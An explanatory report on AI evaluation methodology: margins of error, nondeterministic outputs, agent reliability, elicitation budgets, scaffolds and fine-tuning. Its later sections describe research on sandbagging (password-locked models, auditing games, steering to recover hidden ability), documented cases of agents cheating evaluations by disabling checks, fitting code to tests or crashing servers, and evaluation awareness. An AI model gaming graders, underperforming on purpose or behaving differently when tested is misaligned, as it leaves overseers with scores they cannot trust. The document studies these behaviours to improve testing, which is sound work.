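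Even a low bound may not be reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. After 300 failures, the true success rate could still be 1%, and at that rate someone who made 500 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. The attempts also have to be independent and of the right kind, since 300 tries at one task or with a poor prompt reveal little about other tasks or better prompts. The medical guide similarly advises anyone who reads "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them.

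### Accuracy on the benchmark and beyond it

An evaluator should count data noise, the uncertainty from the choice of questions, only if the claim extends beyond the 200 questions to others of their kind. If the claim is only about those 200, they are not a sample from a larger set, so the only uncertainty is in how the model answers them.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, call these benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the paper as AI 800-3 in February. They tested 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (a selection from the GPQA science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual test).

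They compared simple averages with generalised linear mixed models (GLMMs), which are well established in other fields but uncommon in AI testing. The evaluator fits one equation to all the results, in which the probability of a correct answer depends on the AI model's ability and the question's difficulty. The evaluator treats the difficulties as random effects, meaning draws from a common distribution.

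According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, a well-specified GLMM gave much the same estimates of generalised accuracy as averaging did, but with narrower intervals. The summary also notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A developer could then truthfully report that its model beat a rival on GPQA-Diamond, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that the model is better at such questions generally.

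The method also separates noise between questions from noise between repeated attempts at the same question. The models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading simple tables and the other about spotting invalid arguments. On the table task, they answered each question fairly consistently but did much better on some questions than on others. On the argument task, performance varied less between questions and more between attempts at the same question. An evaluator with a limited budget would therefore do better to add questions to the table task and repeat runs on the argument task. The method's difficulty estimates also showed that GPQA-Diamond's chemistry questions were particularly hard for these models, and that the question writers' own difficulty labels were a weak guide.

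The narrower intervals require more assumptions, for example about how difficulty varies between questions. If those assumptions are badly wrong, the intervals may be too. Evaluators can check some of the assumptions against the data, but they can't check whether the questions resemble a random sample of any larger set. Experts usually write benchmark questions with a particular aim, often to make them hard, and nobody has a list of all possible graduate-level science questions to sample from.

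### Why the same model gives different answers

Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of each token (a word or part of a word). Repeated runs of the same prompt often produce different text even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable token and should therefore produce the same text every time.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* demonstrates this with an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B. The researchers asked it 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to tell them about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. The next words gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" in 992 responses and "New York City" in the other 8.

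The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which its chips add numbers, so how busy the server is can change the results very slightly. When two tokens are almost equally probable, that is enough to change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the text depends on which one is chosen.

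The researchers rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depended on batch size, and all 1,000 texts were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the job took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown, about 34%, for a widely available serving program. Evaluators who host an open-weight model themselves can therefore now repeat a run exactly, if they accept the slowdown and keep the same hardware and software. Evaluators who use a company's servers depend on the company to offer this.

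Setting the temperature to zero is a poor way to stabilize scores, even when it reduces randomness, because it can change the ability being tested. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for programming, in a simple scaffold. The model solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature of 1.0 but only 20.4% at zero. Miller advises evaluators to leave the temperature alone and average over repeated answers.

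### Agents that succeed only sometimes

Small differences matter more for agents because each step depends on earlier ones. Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models, each in two scaffolds and at two temperatures. They ran each combination ten times on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst scores for each combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and two attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. An improvement of two or three points from a single run may therefore be due to chance.

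These differences come from prediction noise alone, since the tasks never changed. For DeepSWE-preview in the other scaffold, which averaged 34.4%, the standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. The usual formula for 34.4% on 500 tasks gives a standard error of 2.1 points, which includes both prediction noise and the choice of tasks. Comparing the squares of the two figures suggests that each source contributed roughly half the variance in this case. An evaluator who reported only the spread between runs would understate the result's uncertainty.

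An average also doesn't show how often the agent solves any particular task. Given five attempts at each task, the same set-up solved 52.9% of tasks at least once (pass@5) but only 15.5% all five times (pass^5). The stronger Devstral-2 was more consistent, at 76.2% and 49.1%. Pass@5 is the relevant measure for claims about an attacker who can retry until something works, and repeated attempts are also a form of elicitation. Pass^5 matters more to a company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised.

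On longer tasks, scores can vary widely between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a version of Qwen scored 0.80 on an expense claim task in one run and 0.10 in another. On the same task, a version of Gemini scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. A comparison based on one run of each model could have favored either by a wide margin.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic attempt to measure this. The Princeton team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents did 165 tasks from GAIA, which require web searches and work with files, and 26 of the 50 tasks from τ-bench's simulated airline help desk. The other 24 were left out because other researchers had found errors in them. Each agent did every task five times. The team also reworded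 the instructions, changed data formats, deliberately made tools fail, and asked each agent how confident it was in its answer.

They calculated twelve measures from the results, in four groups: consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failures, and safety, meaning how often and how badly an agent broke rules. Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of releases, but overall reliability, which combines the first three groups, improved only slightly. The gain was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Most agents coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when the task was rephrased. Recent models estimated their average success rate better, but on GAIA they were no better at telling which of their own answers were wrong. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

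Part of the lag may come from how the team measured consistency. For each task, they took the share of successful runs *p* and calculated (2*p* − 1)². An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, and so does one that fails all five. Four successes give 0.36, and three give 0.04. A model that goes from always failing a hard task to solving it half the time therefore scores lower, although most users would call that progress. The score measures how predictable the agent is, but it shouldn't be read as a measure of quality. The team acknowledges other limits, including that they used only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and had a language model judge safety.

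The practical conclusion doesn't depend on the exact formula. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on an earlier version of the study with 14 models, points out that two agents with the same accuracy can fail very differently. If an agent always fails on the same tasks, its users can avoid those tasks or fix the fault, which they can't do if it fails on different tasks each time. The comment urges NIST to make repeated runs a basic part of testing agents, whereas the draft guidance treated the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

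### What to record

A second evaluator may get a different score because of random variation, or because the company hosting the model has changed it without changing its name. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns in its guide that providers may serve the same model with different limits on the length of text it can process, or store its parameters with fewer digits to save memory (quantisation). Faults in the serving software, or in the template that marks who is speaking in a conversation, can also make a model perform worse in ways that are hard to see from an average score. The Network advises evaluators to try a few items first, compare the results with published scores, and investigate any large discrepancy.

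For others to repeat a test, the record should therefore name the benchmark, the exact model version, the provider and any known details of how the provider runs the model. It should include the exact version of the test code, the prompts, the scoring rules, and settings such as temperature and reasoning effort (how much the model works through a problem before answering). The Network also wants full logs of everything the model received and produced, including its interactions with tools. If another language model did the grading, the record should include its logs too.

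Evaluators should label each run as a trial, a development run or a final test. Otherwise a reader of the logs can't tell whether a published score of 80% came from the planned test or was the best of six attempts.

Full transcripts let readers check things the original evaluators didn't score. The Princeton team used a language model to read the transcripts from the τ-bench runs and found that the agents' most common violation was making wrong charges and refunds, which the final scores would not have revealed. Readers can also find that a model failed because a tool crashed, or that the grader marked a correct answer wrong.

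### Repeating a result and confirming a conclusion

The strictest kind of reproduction is getting the same text, word for word. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) describes two looser kinds. Results reproducibility means that someone reimplements the method and gets statistically similar values. Inferential reproducibility means that people using different set-ups reach similar conclusions.

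If a rerun of the laboratory test gave 79% instead of 80%, it would reproduce the result well enough, and matching the text of the answers would add little. But a rerun would also reproduce any flaw in the questions. For a decision about safeguards, it would be more useful for a second team to write its own open-ended questions, use a different scaffold and check whether the model could still diagnose most faults. The model could score 60% on this second test and still support the same conclusion. If the conclusion changed, the developer would learn that it had depended on the format. Nguyen notes that claims about the best method in AI research often fail in this way when someone changes the experimental settings.

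Reproducing results seems largely impossible with closed models. Outsiders can't host them, providers can change them without notice, and companies eventually withdraw them, as happened to a cybersecurity researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed. If reproducibility means getting the same output from the same system, evaluators of closed models will usually fail to achieve it, and almost nobody could meet a standard that required it.

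The objection holds for exact repetition but is weaker for other kinds of reproduction. A second team can run the test independently and see whether it gets a similar score, though this must be arranged before the company withdraws that version of the model. Afterwards, anyone with the logs can mark the answers again, correct the answer key and recalculate the margins of error. Item-by-item results also allow a paired comparison between a retired model and a new one, provided that the questions, conditions and marking are the same. None of this later analysis is possible if the developer saved only an overall score, such as 80%, and that has little to do with the model being closed.

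Outsiders who rely on a developer's logs have to trust that the developer kept all of them and didn't select the good runs. Some transcripts are also too dangerous to publish. An outside evaluator who was present for the test, or who can inspect the records in confidence, can reduce both problems.

Nobody can run new experiments on a retired model. This matters most when the model failed the original test, because nobody can find out whether better prompts or tools would have helped it pass.

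## Elicitation experiments: how much effort it takes to find what a model can do

Evaluators usually cap how long an agent can work on a task, in steps, minutes, dollars or tokens. The cap limits the cost of testing, and until late 2025 it rarely changed scores much, because many models got stuck well before reaching it. In March 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, reported that this was no longer true for cyber tasks.

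AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes two parallel experiments. AISI and Irregular, a company that also tests models' cyber abilities, each tested models released by the end of November 2025 on some of its private tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. No model could take in that much text at once, so the software compressed the earlier history. The newer models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, while the older ones gained less. About 8% of AISI's tasks went unsolved until the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

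Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, or five to six points per doubling. Gaining another five or six points would therefore take another 50 million tokens per attempt. A run at AISI's limit cost about $10 on average, so ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $10,000. AISI acknowledges that it had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely and could not fully separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's.

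AISI's later post *More compute, more capability* shows how a token cap affects a model's time horizon, a popular measure of progress. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which the model succeeds at a set rate, here 80%. For the best models on AISI's cyber tasks, the estimated horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute and millions on one that takes an hour, so a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first.

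The 14-hour figure is less certain than the direction of the change. AISI has put the longest task in this suite at 12 hours, so an estimate of 14 hours extrapolates the fitted curve beyond the data. AISI also found that two models from spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. Testing models like these with a larger token budget reveals little without harder tasks.

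### Prompts and reasoning effort

Changing the prompt is the kind of elicitation that takes the least effort. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of prompting six models on seven benchmarks. They included the plain prompt that a public leaderboard uses, a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and two methods that used software to search for good instructions and worked examples. Using the best prompt for each model raised average accuracy by about 6 percentage points.

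Nearly all the gain came from asking the model to reason. Average accuracy was 61.4% with a simple prompt, 66.2% with step-by-step reasoning and 66.3% with the automated search. The smallest model gained 12.6 points, while o3 Mini, which already reasons before it answers, gained only 2.3. The models' ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks. On one, o3 Mini scored 77.1% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 76.3% with the leaderboard's prompt, but with each model's best prompt o3 Mini scored 78.4% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 80.6%. Those gaps are within the margins of error, so chance may explain some of the reordering, but the average gain is too large to be due to chance.

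Many newer models reason without being asked to, and the evaluator chooses how much. The settings have names such as "high", which are hard to compare across models. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), "high" meant 4,096 tokens of reasoning for Anthropic's models, but OpenAI did not disclose what its settings meant. If a report gives only the name of the setting, readers cannot tell whether two models were allowed the same amount of reasoning.

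In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) report the broadest test of how much extra computation improves results. They ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. Each model made ten attempts at every task with a simple scaffold and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. An attempt succeeded if any of its answers was right. The table shows the average gain from raising the usual token budget to the study's limit, and the gain from allowing more than one answer.

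| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's limit | Gain from larger budget | Gain from repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 17.3 points |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
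| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

Models had no tools on Humanity's Last Exam, so the extra tokens went into more reasoning and more answers. The FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems. Scores on the two programming benchmarks seem to gain almost nothing, but the usual budgets for these benchmarks were already large. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on the same two benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Both results can be right because the gain depends on the starting budget.

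On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, although the study allowed more than 600 times as many. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code, and little where feedback is weak.

### Repeated attempts

If a model has a chance *p* of succeeding on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. A 5% chance per attempt becomes 23% over five attempts, 40% over ten and 64% over twenty. An evaluator who runs the task once will most likely report a failure, but an attacker who can pay for twenty attempts, at about $10 each, will probably succeed.

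The formula applies to a single task, not to a benchmark average. An average of 5% could mean that the model has a 5% chance on every task, or that it always solves one task in twenty and never solves the rest. In the second case, more attempts add nothing. Real results fall in between. The programming agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved an average of 34.4% of tasks per attempt. If it had the same chance on every task, it would have solved 88% of them at least once in five attempts, but it solved 52.9%. Evaluators therefore have to measure success over several attempts rather than calculate it from the average.

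Repeated attempts can also be less useful when nobody can tell which ones succeeded. McFadyen and colleagues tested this by telling the models whether each answer was correct in half of the runs, and only that it had been saved in the other half. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without it. Feedback made no statistically significant difference on FrontierMath, TerminalBench or HealthBench.

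Even the runs without feedback somewhat overstate the models' abilities, because the researchers gave credit for the best answer. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Scoring the best of many attempts is fair for hacking, because a hacker finds out at once whether an exploit works, but not for laboratory advice given to a novice, who may take weeks to discover that it was wrong.

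An evaluator can spend the same number of tokens on one long attempt or on several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues found that separate attempts worked best on question-and-answer benchmarks and worst on tasks where the model changes a working environment as it goes. Irregular proposes choosing a budget by cost per success (the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes). On hard tasks, this figure first falls as the budget grows, because very short runs rarely succeed, and then rises, because longer runs mostly prolong failures. The budget with the lowest cost per success is the cheapest for attacking at scale, but it doesn't reveal the most a model can do, since a rich attacker may pay ten times as much for a success that no short run would produce.

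### Tools and scaffolds

Building a scaffold takes skilled labour as well as computing time, and the evidence on how much the scaffold matters is mixed. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, the benchmark of web searches and file work that the Princeton team also used. The first scaffold was a loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. The second divided the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer, and the third made the model write a full plan before it began. Each combination of model and scaffold had three tries at every question.

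Starace had registered a prediction that the choice of scaffold would move the score by at least 10 points for some model, and it did. The largest gap was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions. However, a software fault spoiled many of that model's runs, and the gap shrinks to 14 points if those runs count as failures. Another prediction, that the best models would depend least on their scaffold, was wrong. GPT-5.5's score varied by only 4 to 6 points, but Opus 4.7 gained more from the elaborate scaffolds on the harder questions than the two smaller Anthropic models did. The simple loop also had somewhat different tools from the other two scaffolds, so the scaffolds' structure may not explain the whole difference.

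METR found no such effect in software work. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) compared METR's general-purpose scaffolds with the commercial coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI had built for their own models. In repeated random resamples of the results, Claude Code beat METR's simple loop 50.7% of the time, and Codex beat METR's scaffold only 14.5% of the time. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result. People normally interact with these tools as they work, and GPT-5 sometimes ended a run by offering further help even though no user was present.

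*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* likewise found that the same model's pass rates differed by at most 8 percentage points between coding scaffolds, although the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. A tight token limit could easily turn that difference in efficiency into a difference in score. Several competent scaffolds seem to do about equally well on programming when the token budget is generous, but evaluators probably can't assume the same for other tasks or smaller budgets.

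Scaffolds with similar average scores can also succeed on different tasks. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a case study of CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing published research, found that every task was solvable with at least one scaffold for both Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. Nobody could have achieved that 100% in advance, because it requires knowing which scaffold will work on which task. Still, the result means that failing a task with one scaffold did not show that either model lacked the ability to solve it.

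### Fine-tuning and hidden abilities

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples, is the most demanding method, because the evaluator needs access to the model's parameters or to a training service. Its results are also harder to interpret, because a model that improves may have had the ability all along or may have learned it during the fine-tuning.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes possessing a capability from exhibiting it. A model possesses a capability if some reasonable prompt would bring it out, where "reasonable" excludes prompts that supply the ability. Asking a model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French dictionary into the prompt is not. Experimenters don't know what abilities an ordinary model possesses, so they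 can't tell how much of that ability a method has found.

The researchers avoided this problem by hiding an ability on purpose. They trained models to do their best when a password appeared in the prompt and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The score with the password shows what the model can do, and the researchers then tried to reach that score without it. On tasks that call for long answers, such as programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. When the examples were often wrong, performance stayed lower no matter how many the researchers used.

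Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, made the test harder by setting two teams against each other. One team prepared five models, two of which secretly underperformed on some tests. The other team investigated the models without knowing which two these were. Prompting was unreliable, but fine-tuning on one correct answer to a test question restored full performance in both underperforming models.

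Fine-tuning worked only when the example came from the same test. Training the models to stop refusing did not work. Greenblatt and colleagues, however, had found that training on one kind of problem often unlocked the ability to solve others. The later models came from a team that was trying to defeat the investigators, so it is safer to plan around the result from those models.

Fine-tuning sometimes improved the honest models too, so a rise in score doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). This matters less when the goal is to find out what the model can do. If fine-tuning on one example raises the score, anyone who can fine-tune the model can get the higher performance, whether the example revealed the ability or taught it.

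In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful attempts, failed to recover the ability in some locked models, while fine-tuning on good demonstrations recovered it.

An alternative is to edit the numbers inside the model while it runs. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, compared a model's internal state when it was answering honestly with its state when it was hiding its ability. The average difference gives a direction *v*. They then replaced the internal state *h* with

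*h* − (*h*·*v*)*v* + *t v*

The middle term removes the state's value along that direction, and the last term inserts *t*, its value in honest answers. Across eleven locked models, this edit recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between hidden and full performance, about as much as fine-tuning did.

The method worked because the lock behaved like a switch. In one small model, the value was −28 when locked and +68 when unlocked, and accuracy jumped at roughly +31, about 61% of the way between them. Setting the value to zero left it below that point and recovered only 26% of the gap. This may explain why earlier attempts to steer models in this way failed. It is also a reason for caution about negative results in general, because an elicitation method can have no effect until it is strong enough.

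These experiments are easier than the real problem in some respects. For the password-locked models, Le and colleagues took the honest state from runs that included the password, which a real evaluator wouldn't have. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) avoids needing the password by writing the first words of the model's answer, which recovers part of the ability and provides a rough substitute for the honest state. Le and colleagues' method also failed on models trained with circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing as well as its answers.

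Taylor and colleagues caution that a password lock may be easier to undo than underperformance that arises from a model's own goals or reasoning. The most dependable method also requires correct examples, which evaluators may not have for the tasks that worry them most. Greenblatt and colleagues make the same point about models whose hidden abilities exceed what the people writing the demonstrations can do. These results are good evidence that fine-tuning recovers hidden abilities better than prompting does, but they don't show that a model lacks an ability if it still fails after fine-tuning.

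### Tuning on some items and reporting on others

More effort can also make a score too high. Suppose the developer in the laboratory example tries ten prompts, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and chance moves each prompt's score up or down by about 2 points. The highest of the ten scores will average about 83%, so reporting it would overstate the model's accuracy by about 3 points.

The problem gets worse when evaluators revise the prompt after seeing the model's mistakes. If the model missed six questions about incubation times, an evaluator might add "check the incubation times" to the prompt. The score on those questions will probably go up, but the new prompt may not help a user troubleshooting a different fault. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) describes this as one way elicitation can overestimate a model's abilities, and recommends the standard machine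 learning remedy of tuning on one set of tasks and testing on another.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls tuning on the same items used to report results one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Its procedure starts by dividing the items into three sets with no overlap. With 200 laboratory questions, for example, the developer might put 4 in an exploratory set, 150 in a tuning set and 46 in an evaluation set, and record how it allocated them.

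The developer first tries the exploratory questions by hand and reads the answers to see whether the model understands the task or refuses it. The Network suggests using two to five items for this. Next, the developer works on the tuning set, usually 70–80% of the items, changing the prompt, the reasoning effort and other settings. It records each change, the reason for it and its effect on the score, including for settings it later discards. Once the settings are final, the developer runs the model with them on the evaluation set, the remaining 20–30% of items, which nobody has looked at during tuning, and reports only the score from that run.

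This makes the result less precise. A score of 80% on 46 questions has a margin of error of about ±12 points, more than twice the margin on all 200. The Network says in a footnote that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of items usually matters more. A developer with 2,000 questions could tune on 300 and keep nearly all the rest for the result. A developer with 200 might do better to write more questions than to follow the percentages.

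Some failures in the final run are the evaluator's fault and should not count against the model. Guidelines from METR (2024) separate these spurious failures from real ones. If a tool crashes, the evaluator may repair it and rerun the task, even in the final test. If the model gives up too early, the evaluator can try to fix that on the development tasks but has to count it as a failure in the final test. In METR's own comparison of coding tools, the scoring code rejected correct answers because they contained stray spaces, so the researcher rescored those runs.

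AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* adds a pilot study and a baseline against which evaluators can measure what their effort gained. AISI's researchers also report elicitation methods that didn't work. This helps outside readers, because a low score is better evidence that a model can't do a task if ten attempts to raise the score have failed.

### How much effort is enough

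Evaluators disagree about when to stop trying to improve a model's performance. Some want every model to have the same prompts, tools and budget, so that scores are comparable. Others want the best performance they can get from each model, even if each needs a different set-up. AISI has proposed matching the effort to what a realistic attacker could manage. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* summarises the Network's discussions in late 2025. Members agreed that the choice between best-case and ordinary performance depends on the purpose of the test, but they left open what an evaluator with limited time should try first.

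A common protocol suits claims that compare models, such as "the new model is no more capable than the old one". If one team tests its model with an excellent scaffold and another uses a poor one, the gap between their scores may reflect the teams more than the models. But a common protocol can also be unfair, since a low token limit hides more of a newer model's ability. AISI found that one recent model's time horizon rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours at 50 million. McFadyen and colleagues suggest comparing models over a wide range of matched budgets, so that the comparison is fair and doesn't depend on one arbitrary limit.

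Seeking a model's best performance makes sense when the claim is that it can't do something, because an untried method might work. METR's guidelines call for a good-faith best effort on the development tasks. But this work has no natural end, and evaluators rarely put equal effort into each model. According to Starace, METR spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon study and much less on the others, and it treats its published figures as lower bounds. AISI said in 2024 that it was still a long way from being able to claim results close to the most a well-motivated attacker could achieve.

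Matching elicitation effort to an attacker's resources suits a claim about a particular risk, for example that people with no training and a few hundred dollars would get little help from the model. The evaluator can then leave out methods that such people couldn't use. McFadyen and colleagues treat performance at low budgets as relevant to poorly funded misuse, and performance at high budgets as relevant to well-resourced attackers. The weakness of this approach is that attackers' resources change. Computation gets cheaper, and amateurs can use a scaffold that took experts a month to build as soon as someone publishes it.

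For a decision about safeguards, it seems right to start with the attacker, because otherwise "enough effort" has no meaning. Evaluators still need to leave a margin for better techniques, as the Frontier Model Forum advises. AISI's early plan was to begin with automated tests that take a few days, then add one to two weeks of tailored elicitation if the tests showed something worrying. This saves effort but depends on the automated tests not missing anything, and AISI listed whether they would as an open question.

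A low score means little unless the evaluator reports how hard they tried to elicit the capability. Besides the settings needed to repeat a run, readers need to know the token, time and cost limits, the number of attempts and how the evaluator counted them, the tools and scaffold, whether safeguards were on, and whether anyone fine-tuned the model. They also need to know which settings the evaluator tried and rejected, and whether the items used for tuning were separate from those used for the reported results. If the claim concerns misuse, the evaluator should state what resources they assume the attacker has.

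The most useful addition to a report is the score at several budgets. If the score was still rising at the largest budget, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", beyond which a larger budget no longer lets the model solve harder tasks. A score that has stopped rising is better evidence of a limit in the model, but the cause may instead be a limit on turns or a scaffold that doesn't keep track of earlier work. Suppose two evaluators report that a model solved 2% of a set of hacking tasks. One made a single attempt per task with 500,000 tokens. The other made ten attempts per task and saw no improvement between 10 million and 50 million tokens, from a second scaffold, or from fine-tuning. Only the second report gives a reader much reason to think that an attacker using the model would also fail.

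## Tests on models that cheat, hold back or recognise the test

A margin of error covers only chance, not the errors that arise when a model doesn't work on the task as the evaluator intended. In the laboratory example, a model with web access might find the answer key online, which would make its score of 80% too high. It might instead get questions wrong on purpose (sandbagging), which would make the score too low. A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is, or may be, in a test (evaluation awareness), which can make the score too high or too low. More runs don't solve these problems, because the same error can recur every time.

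### Cheating

In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, searched its logs of past agent tests for cheating. Hamin and Edelman define cheating in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* as exploiting a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how the evaluator implemented it. The model doesn't have to break a stated rule or know that it is doing anything wrong, because the score is misleading regardless.

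CAISI distinguishes two types of cheating. In solution contamination, the agent finds the answer during the test, which can happen even if the benchmark is newer than the model's training data. In grader gaming, the agent satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the task. CAISI used language models to flag suspicious logs, and people confirmed each case of successful cheating.

| Benchmark | What the agents did | Share of logs in which cheating succeeded |
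|---|---|---|
| Cybench (puzzles from hacking competitions) | Found solutions online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | Looked up later code that contained the fix | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or fitted the code to the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (exploiting known software flaws) | Crashed the server without using the flaw | 4.8% |

These figures are lower bounds, averaged over several models. All five cases in the third row came from o4-mini, which attempted 498 tasks, so its score was about one percentage point too high. The other four models gained nothing in this way. The CVE-Bench figure is more serious because if a model scored 20% there and 4.8 percentage points came from cheating, almost a quarter of its successes would be false.

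Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. CAISI found that all 14 models in one analysis had tried to guess a Cybench answer at least once, though no guess was right. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports attempts by every model AISI checked, all newer than most of CAISI's. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of its runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. That figure counts attempts, so it isn't comparable with the table. AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and believes none of its published scores include successful cheating.

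It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. CAISI's *Background* describes an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made benchmark tasks impossible to solve honestly, so any pass required cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. AISI found no such trend in its cyber tests, where an honest solution was normally available, and suspects that the details of training matter more. In either case, evaluators can't assume that a new model will cheat as rarely as the last one did.

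### Sandbagging

A model might underperform, or "sandbag", on a test of dangerous capabilities to hide what it can do, as IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* explains. This is harder to spot than cheating because a deliberate mistake can look exactly like a genuine one. Researchers therefore build models that sandbag and see whether investigators can identify them.

In Taylor, Black and colleagues' auditing game, fine-tuning raised the scores of both sandbagging models but also of some honest ones. An investigator who treated any improvement as proof of sandbagging would therefore accuse honest models, but requiring a large improvement could mean missing mild sandbagging.

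The game also had too few models to give a useful error rate. If each sandbagging model counts as one independent trial, a method with two successes out of two could still miss as many as 78% of such models, by the same formula as for an agent that fails every attempt. That bound applies only to models like the ones in the game, and nobody knows whether a model that learned to sandbag by itself would resemble them.

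Detecting sandbagging matters even when fine-tuning recovers the hidden ability, because sandbagging on one test casts doubt on the model's low scores on all the others. The safety argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) depends partly on the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The report lists as a limitation of this argument that those capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes.

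### Evaluation awareness

When AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations in November 2026, along with Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards against misuse.

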